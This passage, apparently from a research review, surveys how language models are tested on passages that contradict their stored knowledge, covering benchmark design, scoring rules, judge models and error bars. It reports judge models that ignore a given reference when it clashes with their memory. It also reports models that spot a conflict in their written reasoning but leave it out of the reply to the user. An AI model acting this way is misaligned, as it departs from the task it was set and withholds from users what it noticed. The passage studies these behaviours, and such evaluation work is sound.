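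*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common the problem is. The study selected questions from five popular benchmarks whose answers can change, such as which country has the most people, and searched the web for current answers. By July 2025, the answer key was outdated for between 24% and 64% of those questions, depending on the benchmark. The lowest figure was for Natural Questions, the source of many of Longpre and colleagues' altered passages. On that benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the key marked wrong 24% of the time. These figures are approximate because the search found the right answer only about 90% of the time in a manual check, and they cover only questions whose answers can change.

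Facts that cannot change, such as a book's author or a person's birthplace, avoid the problem. Updating the answer key solves only part of it, because no single key can be right for models trained at different times. For example, a key that lists Trump as president would misjudge a model whose training ended in mid-2024, when Biden was president.

### Asking the model without the passage

An evaluator can check this directly by first asking the question without the passage. The reply shows what the model has in memory, whether right, wrong or out of date, and the evaluator can use it as that model's memory answer.

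Longpre and colleagues used a similar-sounding check, keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage. This confirms that the model can read the passage, but it can pass without having known the fact beforehand.

A single question without the passage can also mislead, because a model that has never learned where a city is will sometimes guess correctly among the seven continents. Asking several times and in several wordings catches most lucky guesses. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) measured models' confidence fact by fact and found it close to 1 for known facts and mostly near 0 for unknown ones, which suggests that the result is usually clear-cut.

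The opposite error, labelling a fact "unknown" when the model has stored it, is harder to catch. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning at length. The share would presumably be lower for an altered-passage test, which asks about a fact in only one direction. An altered passage looks much like the Wikipedia text that helped those models produce what they had stored. It may therefore bring back a fact that the bare question did not, and some items labelled "unknown" will contain a conflict after all. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, so an evaluator should run the knowledge check with the same reasoning setting as the test.

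### How TriState-Bench sorts facts for each model

Jiang, Wu and colleagues introduced the most thorough version of this check, TriState-Bench, in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (June 2026). They object that earlier benchmarks, including the altered passages of Longpre and colleagues, label an item as a conflict regardless of what the tested model learned in training.

The researchers began with 6,471 facts from DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia. The answers are people, places or scientific terms. They spread the facts across categories such as occupation and era. They needed some facts that models get wrong, and a language model asked to suggest facts would have kept producing famous ones. Each fact comes with three differently worded questions, one correct passage and one altered passage.

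The calibration then runs separately for every model:

1. The model answers each of the three questions without a passage, always choosing the most probable next word. This gives its default answer.
2. It answers each question several more times with some randomness, to show how stable the default is.
3. A question counts as matched if the default answer is right and enough of the random ones are too. It counts as missed if the default is wrong and few of the random ones are right. Anything in between is uncertain.
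4. The model knows the fact if all three questions are matched, and has it wrong if all three are missed. The researchers drop every other fact for that model.

They combine the sorted facts with passages to make three states, and sample 400 items for each:

- **Correction:** the model is wrong and the passage is right.
- **Resistance:** the model is right and the passage is wrong.
- **Agreement:** both are right.

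An ordinary altered-passage test corresponds to the resistance state, with the agreement state as its control, but the scoring is reversed. Jiang, Wu and colleagues want a model to resist a false passage, so in the resistance state they count the answer from memory as correct.

The table shows how often four models gave the true answer, as a percentage of items. A reply had to match the answer exactly.

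| Model | Known fact, no passage | Known fact, original passage (agreement) | Known fact, altered passage (resistance) | Fact the model had wrong, correct passage (correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91 | 64.75 | 4.5 | 59.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.75 | 82.75 | 5.25 | 91.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.25 | 86 | 1 | 89.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.25 | 93.75 | 1.75 | 86.5 |

The models demonstrably knew the facts in the third column of figures, but after they read the altered passages, almost none of their replies matched the original answers. All four gave Paris as the capital of France without a passage, and Lyon after reading a passage that named Lyon. The scores don't show how many of the non-matching replies gave the passage's answer, because a garbled or wordy reply also fails an exact match.

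The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B gave the memory answer to 44.3% of ConFiQA's simplest questions, but to only 0.75% of TriState-Bench's resistance items. Missing knowledge can't explain the lower rate, since TriState-Bench had confirmed that the model knew the facts. Differences in the passages, prompts and scoring must account for most of the gap. Leftover mentions of original names in ConFiQA may contribute, and so may its looser matching, which accepts replies that contain more than the answer.

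TriState-Bench leaves out cases where both the model's own answer and the passage are wrong. These cases are a useful control for an altered-passage test because they show how well a model reads altered text when it doesn't know the true fact. If a model gives the passage's answer for 90% of the facts it doesn't know and 70% of those it does, knowing the fact may reduce the rate by up to 20 percentage points. The comparison is only approximate because known facts also tend to be about more famous subjects.

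### Different items for each model

A drawback of sorting facts separately for each model is that no two models get quite the same test. In TriState-Bench, the share of facts that a model got wrong ranged from 11.1% to 20.3%. Models also knew places unusually well and scientific terms unusually poorly.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. An evaluator has 100 altered passages, 50 about famous facts and 50 about obscure ones. Model A knows all the famous facts and 10 of the obscure ones. Model B knows all 100. Both give the memory answer for 40% of the famous facts they know and 10% of the obscure facts they know, and the passage answer in all other cases.

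| Items counted (invented figures) | Memory answers, model A | Memory answers, model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 21 of 100 (21%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Those the model itself knew | 21 of 60 (35%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Those both models knew | 21 of 60 (35%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

Model B seems to rely on memory more than model A does when there is no filter, but less when each model has its own filter. The two models answer the same questions only in the last row, so only that row shows that they behave identically.

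The remedy is to report results on the items that all the models knew, alongside each model's results on all the items it knew. The shared set can be much smaller than the original. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of 142. The shared set also leans towards well-known facts, and it shrinks when a weaker model joins the comparison. Each model's own results are still needed because they cover the facts that only the stronger models know.

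### Whether a stronger memory is harder to override

We have so far treated each fact as either known or unknown, but a model can also hold a fact more or less firmly. The evidence is mixed on the intuitive idea that firmly held facts are harder to override.

Longpre and colleagues compared T5 models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On training questions, and on new questions that shared answers with them, the memorisation ratio rose with model size from under 15% to at least 50%. These models are old and small by current standards, but Bi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024. On ConFiQA's simplest questions, the ratio was 29.4% for Llama-2-7B, 34.4% for Llama-2-13B and 82.5% for GPT-4o. Neither team first asked the questions without a passage. Larger models know more facts, so part of each rise may have come from more passages contradicting something the model knew.

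Longpre and colleagues found that T5 favoured well-known replacements, but this does not help here because they did not vary how well known the original answer was.

For explicit suppositions, such as the one about cats and vegetables, Li and colleagues concluded that models override world knowledge better when that knowledge is stronger, the opposite of what one would expect. They measured how strongly each of five models preferred "fish" or "cabbages", first without a supposition and then with one. The two measurements were correlated in every model, with coefficients from 0.61 to 0.91.

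That conclusion depends on the order of subtraction, which they don't state. They describe both measures as a difference between the log-probabilities of the two words. If they subtracted "cabbages" from "fish" in the first measure and "fish" from "cabbages" in the second, a positive correlation supports their reading. If they subtracted in the same order both times, the correlation means that models which already gave "cabbages" a relatively high probability on an item continued to do so, which is nearly the opposite of their reading. Comparing the models gives their reading only weak support. GPT-3 had the strongest world knowledge and also did best with suppositions, but there is no clear pattern among the other four.

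Even if Li and colleagues are right, both sets of results could hold. Knowing reality well may make it easier to see what a supposition changes. Without an "if" to mark the change, a model with a firm memory of the original fact has more reason to treat an altered passage as mistaken. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a fact that appears often in training text probably also appears more often in "what if" sentences, which a model could have memorised.

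T5's training may also have taught it to ignore passages. Longpre and colleagues trained it on passages fetched by a search program, some of which did not contain the answer. The memorisation ratio rose as the search got worse and fell when the training passages always contained the answer. A larger model may have learned this habit more thoroughly, along with more of the answers.

A direct test would measure how strongly one model has memorized each original fact, then present the same change once as a plain statement and once after an "if". The rest of the wording would have to stay the same, because the style of the evidence can matter as well as the strength of the memory.

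## Scoring the answers

The third premise is that the evaluator correctly sorted every reply as a passage answer, a memory answer or an "other" answer. The usual scores are all based on counts of these classes.

### The four usual measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Rate of passage answers | passage answers ÷ all replies |
| Rate of memory answers | memory answers ÷ all replies |
| Memorisation ratio | memory answers ÷ (memory answers + passage answers) |
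| Exact match | replies that consist of the passage answer and nothing else ÷ all replies |

Studies that report a share of "all replies" differ in which questions they count. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, while Bi and colleagues counted every question. A question that the model can't answer from either passage therefore lowers the rate of passage answers only under Bi and colleagues' method, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

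The memorisation ratio leaves out "other" answers, which can make very different models look alike. Here are two invented models that each answered 100 questions:

| | Passage answers | Memory answers | Other answers | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 18 | 10 | 18 / 90 = 20% |
| Model B | 16 | 4 | 80 | 4 / 20 = 20% |

Model A usually follows the passage, while Model B hardly ever does. Model B's ratio is based on only 20 replies, and the other 80 could be refusals, wrong names from the passage, or mixtures of passage and memory. For example, GPT-4o's ratio of 94.8% on ConFiQA's multi-conflicts set is based on less than a third of its replies.

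The ratio can also improve while the model gets worse. Bi and colleagues tried a prompt that presents the passage as something "Bob said" and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. With this prompt, Llama-3-8B's ratio on the simplest questions fell from 55.3% to 48.2%, an apparent improvement. But its passage answers also fell, from 35.8% to 32.7%, and its "other" answers rose from 19.9% to 37.0%. Evaluators should therefore publish all three rates with the ratio.

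### Replies that land in the wrong class

Most scoring software ignores capitalization and punctuation and searches the reply for the passage answer and the memory answer. This works for replies of one or two words. Longer replies often mention both answers, sometimes to reject one, as Llama-3-8B did when it named Tolkien and added "not Hikaru Nakamura". A simple search finds Nakamura's name and wrongly counts the reply as a passage answer.

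Bi and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule for ConFiQA. A reply counts as a passage answer only if it contains the passage answer, does not negate it and does not mention the original answer. Any reply that contains the original answer counts as a memory answer. The table applies both rules to invented replies about the altered Kyiv passage.

| Reply | Correct class | Simple search | Stricter rule |
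|---|---|---|---|
| South America. | Passage | Passage | Passage |
| Europe, not South America. | Memory | Both | Memory |
| The passage puts Kyiv in South America, although it is really in Europe. | Passage | Both | Memory |

The stricter rule scores the second reply correctly but not the third. In the third, the model answered from the passage and then pointed out the passage's error, yet the rule counts the reply as an answer from memory. If newer models add such corrections more often, the rule will make them appear to rely on memory more than they do.

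Double counting can be common. Bi and colleagues also tested models on altered passages from Natural Questions, where they report the looser count of passage answers. Llama-3-8B gave the passage answer 60.7% of the time and the memory answer 69.5% of the time. These add up to 130.2%, so at least 30.2% of its replies counted as both. A simple remedy is to have the model mark its final answer and score only that.

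Aliases cause the opposite problem, because a correct reply may match neither answer. Longpre and colleagues swapped in names from the same dataset, then read 40 of the replies that their software had labelled "other". Three were versions of the original answer, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros, and five were versions of the passage answer, so one fifth of the sample was in the wrong class. For a model that can only copy words from the passage, the figure was 35%.

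A list of aliases catches many of these replies, but accepting any part of a name could count wrong answers as correct. One of the five replies was "Amsterdam", where the altered passage had "New Amsterdam". This is probably a shortened copy, but Amsterdam is also a different city. Someone should read a sample of the "other" answers to see which kind of mistake is more common.

#### Exact match and the length of replies

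Exact match avoids double counting, since a reply can't exactly match two different answers. But it rejects every correct reply that is a full sentence. On ConFiQA's simplest questions, the eight models that Bi and colleagues tested scored between 0.0% and 2.1% on exact match. Llama-2-7B gave the passage answer 61.5% of the time but scored 0.5%, evidently because it replied in sentences.

The "Bob said" prompt raised Llama-2-7B's exact match from 0.5% to 54.7%, while its passage answers rose only from 61.5% to 77.3%. Most of the jump in exact match must therefore come from shorter replies. Bi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to prefer replies that follow the passage. It then gave the passage answer 78.6% of the time, about as often as Llama-2-7B with the new prompt, but its exact match was only 10.7%.

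Exact match is a reasonable measure if the prompt asks for the answer alone and the models comply. Otherwise, it mainly measures the format of the replies. Tighidet and colleagues used it only as a first step. A language model then judged whether each reply that failed exact match meant the same as the correct answer.

### Language models as judges

A judge model receives the question, a reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the reference. It can handle nicknames, negations and long sentences better than a text search. In an altered-passage test, however, the reference answer is false in the real world, so the judge may rely on facts from its training instead of the reference.

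Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judge models on this problem. Each question had a true reference answer and a false one, with a one-sentence reply matching each. The judge received all four combinations of reference and reply. It was supposed to accept replies that matched the reference and reject those that didn't, even when the reference was false. The table shows how often four of the judges were right on questions from SciQ, a science question set, where guessing would give 50%.

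| Judge | True reference | False reference, chosen at random | True reference | False reference, chosen to be plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

(The true-reference scores differ because the two experiments used different sets of items and replies.)

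The judges made most of their additional mistakes when both the reference and the reply were false, as they are when a model gives the passage answer. A judge that rejects such replies makes the tested model look as if it had ignored the passage. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tried false references that agreed with the judge's memory, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow the procedure but tended not to when the reference contradicted their memory.

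SciQ was the hardest of the four datasets for most judges. The losses were much smaller on PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions. Plausible replacements also reduced the losses, which is another reason to avoid odd ones when editing a passage.

*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge when it disagreed with human annotators. It suggests that stronger models could make the problem worse, based on how GPT-5.2 handled a different task. The direct test of GPT-5 is more encouraging, since the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset.

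Better instructions may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to treat the reference answer as authoritative, even if it was counterfactual, and not to use outside knowledge. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that detailed instructions, worked examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem, and Zhang and colleagues' judge was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model closely related to the one in the second row of the table.

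#### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a score for a judge's mistakes. The correction uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of correct replies that it accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect replies that it rejects. On average:

observed score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity)

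Rearranging this gives the correction:

true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with both the original and the altered passages. The judge's specificity is 95% for both, but its sensitivity falls from 95% for original passages to 70% for altered ones, because it rejects some answers that are correct according to the passage. The observed scores are then 77% and 57%, and the 20-point drop comes entirely from the judge. Correcting the score for the altered passages gives (0.57 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.80, the true score.

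Even a small difference in sensitivity can reverse a result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points because the judge is 3 points less sensitive to replies from one condition. Evaluating more questions doesn't help, because the judge keeps making the same mistakes.

To apply the correction, people have to label separate samples of replies for original and altered passages by hand. Tighidet and colleagues checked their judge on 200 examples and found complete agreement with human labels. That is reassuring for *MemoReason*, but the agreement may not carry over to altered passages, since a judge has much less to disagree with when names are invented.

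### Giving credit for pairs

If each passage is scored separately, a model that ignores the passages and always answers from memory can still score 50%, because it gets every original passage right and every altered one wrong. Paired scoring gives credit only if the model's answers match both the original passage and its altered version, so the same model scores zero.

An evaluator can't calculate the paired score from the separate scores on the original and altered passages. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly on the originals and 70% on the altered passages, it could be right on both in anywhere from 50% to 70% of pairs, depending on how many of its mistakes fall on the same questions, so the evaluator has to record the results question by question.

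In PFaithBench, Zhang and colleagues remove key information from passages and use paired scoring to assess whether models answer or decline. For example, one passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and its partner omits the place and the year. Models are prompted to answer only from the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it isn't sufficient.

The benchmark has 3,344 pairs in four sets. For 1,000 multi-hop questions, the researchers replaced one of the necessary paragraphs with an irrelevant one. For the other questions, a language model removed or blurred the key information. Two postgraduate students checked the results and kept 762 of 1,000 single-hop questions and 791 of 1,000 ConFiQA questions. The ConFiQA questions appear in two sets, one based on the original passages and one on the altered passages.

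The strict paired score requires a correct answer to the first passage and "I don't know" to the second. The table gives averages over the four sets for some of the 39 models.

| Model | Correct with the information | Declined without it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 78.4% | 82.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.5% | 77.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning | 78.5% | 72.2% | 55.2% |
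| Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning | 81.4% | 43.4% | 33.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9% | 87.8% | 32.4% |

Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning was the best of all 39 models at answering when the passage had the information, but its paired score was lower than that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B without reasoning (44.6%). Olmo-3-7B had nearly the same paired score for the opposite reason, because it often declined when it should have answered. Seeing where a model fails therefore requires the two separate scores as well as the paired score.

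The ConFiQA sets provide further evidence that some of the unsupported answers come from memory. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on questions it should answer, after which it almost never declined. When the passage lacked the key information, the model still gave the original answer 30.0% of the time in the set based on original passages, but it gave the altered answer only 1.8% of the time in the set based on altered passages. Lucky guesses or clues left in the text should have helped in both sets, whereas memory could supply only the original, real-world answers.

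PFaithBench doesn't directly pair original passages with altered ones. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning answered 87.1% of the ConFiQA questions correctly from the original passages and 52.3% from the altered passages. It therefore got both versions right for between 39.4% and 52.3% of the questions, but a more exact figure can't be calculated from the published scores. Some of the gap between the two scores may also come from the judge rejecting correct passage answers.

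### Comparing an easy condition with a hard one

Researchers often want to know whether models rely more on memory when a question is harder, for example because it needs more hops. A lower score on hard altered passages isn't enough to show this, since the hard questions may simply be harder to answer from any passage. The original passages show how much harder. The comparison needs four scores:

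difference of drops = (hard original − hard altered) − (easy original − easy altered)

The score on the original passages is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer. The score on the altered passages is the share for which it gives the passage answer.

| Invented results | Easy original | Easy altered | Hard original | Hard altered | Difference of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
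| Model C | 95% | 85% | 60% | 50% | 10 − 10 = 0 points |
| Model D | 95% | 85% | 92% | 50% | 42 − 10 = 32 points |

On the altered passages, both models score 85% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. Model C's score falls just as far on the original passages, so the hard questions are difficult for it whether or not a fact has been altered. Model D answers hard questions well from the original passages and does worse only when the questions are hard and a fact has been altered. We can conclude that model D falls back on memory only if its extra failures are memory answers.

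Tighidet and colleagues report a similar comparison for reasoning effort, using fictitious passages instead of altered ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 3.10 points lower on the fictitious passages at low effort and 4.35 points lower at medium effort. Each drop was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the 1.25-point difference between them was not, so the experiment doesn't show that effort changes the size of the drop.

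#### Scores close to 100%

Comparing drops in score can be misleading when a score is close to its maximum, a problem called a ceiling effect. Suppose a model falls from 98% to 96% in the easy condition and from 80% to 72% in the hard one. The drop in percentage points is four times as large in the hard condition. But the relative increase in errors is larger in the easy condition, where the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, than in the hard one, where it rises by two fifths, from 20% to 28%.

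The drop in points and the relative rise in error rate are both valid measures, so an evaluator should report both and make a strong claim only if they agree. In *MemoReason*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3.37 points lower on the fictitious passages, but its error rate rose by 78%. It also helps to avoid questions that nearly every model gets right. Very hard questions are a problem too, because a model that scores 10% on the original passages can't drop by more than 10 points.

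### Uncertainty over whole documents

An edit that turns the Jordan River into the "His Airness River" can spoil every question about the edited passage. Questions about the same passage are therefore not independent, although the usual formula for the margin of error assumes they are.

If a model is asked ten questions about each of 100 passages and answers 80% of the 1,000 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. But if the model always gets all ten questions about a passage right or all ten wrong, there are only 100 independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error is 4 points. The standard error on real tests usually lies between these two values.

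Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which measures how strongly the results within each passage go together:

1. Subtract the overall average from each question's score.
2. Add up the results for each passage, and square each total.
3. Add up the squares, take the square root, and divide by the number of questions.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula. A difference in scores that looks convincing with the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. On another reading test, RACE-H, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the usual one.

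To compare original and altered passages, the evaluator should subtract one score from the other for each question, then apply the same steps to the differences. Questions that are hard with one passage tend to be hard with the other, so the differences usually vary less than the scores do, which makes the comparison more precise. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

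Tighidet and colleagues used another method, bootstrapping, which needs no formula. *MemoReason* has 100 documents, each with 12 questions and ten fictitious versions. A program draws 100 documents at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all their questions and versions. It calculates the drop for that selection and repeats the process many times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single questions instead would treat 12,000 closely related results as independent and make the interval too narrow.

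The same applies to a difference of drops. If every document appears in all four conditions, the evaluator can calculate one difference of drops per document and measure how much they vary. If these differences have a standard deviation of 30 points across 100 documents, the standard error is 3 points and the 95% interval extends about 6 points in each direction. A test of that size could easily detect model D's 32-point difference, but reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 900 documents.

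## Whether the model was meant to believe the passage

The fourth premise is that the model understood it should answer from the passage. In the Bobby Moore item, the altered passage leads to "Željko Komšić". A model that still answers "Charles III" may have failed to connect the passage's two facts, or it may have connected them but rejected the passage as false. The reply counts as a memory answer either way, but only the failure to connect the facts is a weakness in reasoning.

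To give the passage answer, a model has to infer it from the text and then choose it over the answer in memory. A model can be good at inference and still choose the source that the evaluator didn't want.

### Separating inference from source choice

One way to separate the two is to keep the passage and question the same and change only the instruction. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models short false statements, such as that the capital of France is London, and asked for the capital. They instructed the model either to use only the context or to ignore it. A model got credit only if it answered "London" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second. After further training on this task, three small open models did so 85–95% of the time. They could evidently produce either answer, depending on the instruction.

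Minder and colleagues then copied internal activity from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. In each model they found a single direction within one layer, and moving the activity along it switched the reply between the passage answer and the memory answer. The same direction worked in versions of the model without the extra training, even when the prompt contained no instruction. This suggests that choosing between the passage and memory is at least partly separate from finding either answer. But the statements were very short, so finding the passage answer took little inference.

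Newer models also change their answers when the instructions change. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote false passages about news events, such as one naming the wrong person as Joe Biden's choice for health secretary in December 2020. In a baseline prompt, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two conflicted. In another prompt, called Verify, they told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline. The table shows how often three models gave the passage's false answer.

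| Model | Events before training ended, baseline | Events before training ended, Verify | Events after training ended, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% |

With the baseline prompt, o4-mini gave the passage's answer to 80.5% of questions about events too recent for it to know about, but to only 33.9% of those about earlier events. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is approximate, but poor reading can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Verify then raised the 33.9% to 87.0% using the same passages, with o4-mini switching to the false answer on 976 questions and away from it on only six.

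The models also have different defaults. DeepSeek-V3 usually followed the passage with either prompt, while o4-mini did so mainly when the prompt gave the passage priority. If an evaluator compared them without making the task clear, the ranking would partly reflect these defaults.

### The prompt experiments in ConFiQA

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, designed the "Bob said" prompt that Bi and colleagues later used. Their plain prompt put the question after the passage. They reasoned that a model can answer a factual question from memory but has to read what Bob said to learn what Bob thinks.

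Researchers tested GPT-3.5 on altered passages, using only questions it had answered correctly without a passage. Presenting the passage as something "Bob said" and instructing the model to read the text raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 59.0% to 79.1%. The share that followed the model's memory fell from 32.1% to 7.9%.

Worked examples in the prompt also had a large effect. With the plain prompt, examples based on unaltered passages raised answers from memory to 49.4%, while examples based on altered passages cut them to 6.5%. The answer in an unaltered example could come from either memory or the passage, so only altered examples show the model that it is supposed to answer from the passage.

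Bi and colleagues tried similar prompts on ConFiQA. The table gives the share of passage answers on single-hop questions for models available in 2024. The last column shows the effect of extra training, with the plain prompt.

| Model | Plain prompt | "Based on the given text" | "Bob said" plus instruction | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 72.0% | 77.3% | 92.3% |
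| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 44.4% | 60.3% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 25.7% | 32.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 38.3% | 58.0% | 74.3% |

(Bi and colleagues describe the "Bob said" prompt as including an instruction, but the template they print has only the wording about Bob.)

A prompt changes neither the model's weights nor the facts in the passage, so Qwen2-7B's 34-point rise in passage answers means it could have given the passage answer to at least about a third of the questions all along. Its memory answers fell by 23 points, from 43.3% to 20.3%, and its "other" answers fell by 11. The fall in memory answers is what we would expect if the model switched from memory to the passage. Some of the fall may instead come from the strict scoring rule, which penalises added corrections, because a model may be less likely to add them when asked for Bob's opinion.

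Llama-3-8B's passage answers fell by three points with the same prompt. The published rates for this prompt all end in .0, .3 or .7, which suggests a sample of about 300 questions. If so, the drop could easily be due to chance. The ten-point drop with "based on the given text" is less likely to be due to chance. But on altered passages from Natural Questions, both prompts raised the same model's passage answers from 60.7% to more than 86%, under a looser scoring rule. An evaluator can't assume that one wording will make the task clear to every model on every dataset.

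### What preference training changed

For the last column of the table, Bi and colleagues wrote two replies to each altered passage. One followed the altered facts to the passage answer, and the other followed the real facts to the memory answer. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes one reply more likely relative to another. DPO increases this margin:

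margin = log(new probability of passage reply ÷ old probability) − log(new probability of memory reply ÷ old probability)

The old probabilities come from the model before training, and comparing against them helps limit how far the model changes. After this training, Qwen2-7B gave the passage answer 74.3% of the time with the plain prompt, and its memory answers fell to 11.6%.

The obvious interpretation is that the training changed which source the model relied on. It doesn't seem to have erased the model's memory. None of the four models' scores changed by more than 2.2 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that provides no passage. This evidence is indirect, since TruthfulQA doesn't cover the altered facts.

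But the training may also have taught the models the format of the test. The training examples came from ConFiQA itself, and their replies used fixed sentence templates, so a model could have learned to find the sentence that matches the question and restate it without comment. The form of the models' replies certainly changed, as Llama-2-7B's exact-match score rose from 0.5% to 64.7%.

Bi and colleagues also trained the models on the passage replies alone, without memory replies for comparison. Qwen2-7B's passage answers barely rose, from 24.0% to 24.8%. Its exact-match score stayed at 0.0%, so it apparently hadn't learned the format of the replies. The result therefore doesn't rule out the format explanation, because it doesn't show how much learning the format would have helped.

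The results on Natural Questions are more informative because its passages and questions don't come from ConFiQA, the dataset used for preference training. After that training, Qwen2-7B's passage answers rose from 54.8% to 92.5%, and its memory answers fell from 56.3% to 13.2%. These rates again use the looser rule, so some replies count as both. The preference for the passage carried over to the new dataset, but the short form of reply mostly did not, since exact match rose only from 0.0% to 1.8%.

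Source choice therefore probably explains much of the gain, but training changes the weights, so it could also have made the model better at finding answers. The prompt experiment is cleaner evidence because it leaves the weights unchanged. For Qwen2-7B, the prompt alone produced a gain of 34 points, compared with 50 from training.

Multi-hop questions remained difficult even after training. Llama-2-7B gave the memory answer to only 3.3% of single-hop questions, but on multi-hop questions with one altered fact, it gave the passage answer 54.3% of the time, the memory answer 11.3%, and some other answer 34.4%. A preference for memory can't directly explain most of those failures, so many are probably failures of inference.

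### What a good reply would be

If scores depend so much on which source the model uses, evaluators have to decide which one it should use. Researchers disagree about this, and each side has a good argument.

The best argument for following the passage is that a contradiction between the passage and the model's memory doesn't show which is wrong. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a passage that named Elon Musk as the chief executive of Twitter, but the model answered "Jack Dorsey". The passage was right and the model's memory was out of date. An altered passage looks much like a genuine update, so a model that rejects one will tend to reject the other. Many tasks also concern the document itself. Someone who asks for the delivery date in a contract wants the date written there, even if it is a mistake.

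The argument for keeping to the truth is that people who ask factual questions usually want the facts, and a search can return mistaken or malicious documents. *Task Matters* includes a deliberately absurd passage that recommends putting motor oil on an aching tooth. A model that repeats this advice does not help someone with a toothache. Lai and Huang therefore count only the true answer as correct, even when the prompt gives the passage priority.

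A model can keep to the truth and still use accurate documents. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge. It restored 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced and changed accuracy on true passages by less than one point. This applies to events before the models' training ended, because a model can't fall back on a fact it never learned.

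A third option is to report the conflict. Luo and colleagues consider a user who unknowingly gives a model a document containing an error. If the model silently follows the document, the error spreads, but if it silently uses its memory, the user never learns that the answer contradicts the document, and the model's memory may be wrong. A reply that gives both versions lets the user check. However, frequent or mistaken warnings are a nuisance, and software that expects a short answer may not be able to use them.

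The three positions conflict mainly when a question is about the world. For example, "Europe" is a reasonable answer to "What continent is Kyiv located in?" whatever the passage claims. If the question is about the passage, as in "According to the passage, what continent is Kyiv located in?", a model can honestly answer "South America", because that is what the passage says. Most ConFiQA questions are worded like the first example, so answering from memory with the plain prompt isn't clearly a mistake.

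### How often models report a conflict

Luo and colleagues (November 2026) measured whether models mention the conflict at all. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their own questions came from the health, psychology and economics parts of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For each question, one language model picked the most believable wrong answer and another wrote a document supporting it.

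In a multiple-choice experiment that also drew on two existing datasets, the five models read a document and wrote a justification of two to four sentences before choosing an answer. All five had already shown that they knew the correct answers, and the prompt did not tell them which source to trust. They usually chose the document's false answer, except on one dataset with blatantly false passages. Only about a third of the replies mentioned a conflict.

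Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. But some models, most visibly Gemini and Qwen, sometimes pointed out the conflict and still chose the document's answer. A scorer who looked only at the chosen letter would treat these replies the same as replies from a model that hadn't noticed the conflict.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek also mentioned the conflict more often in their written reasoning than in the justification meant for the user. In those cases the model had noticed the contradiction, so its answer reflects how it handled the contradiction, not a failure to read.

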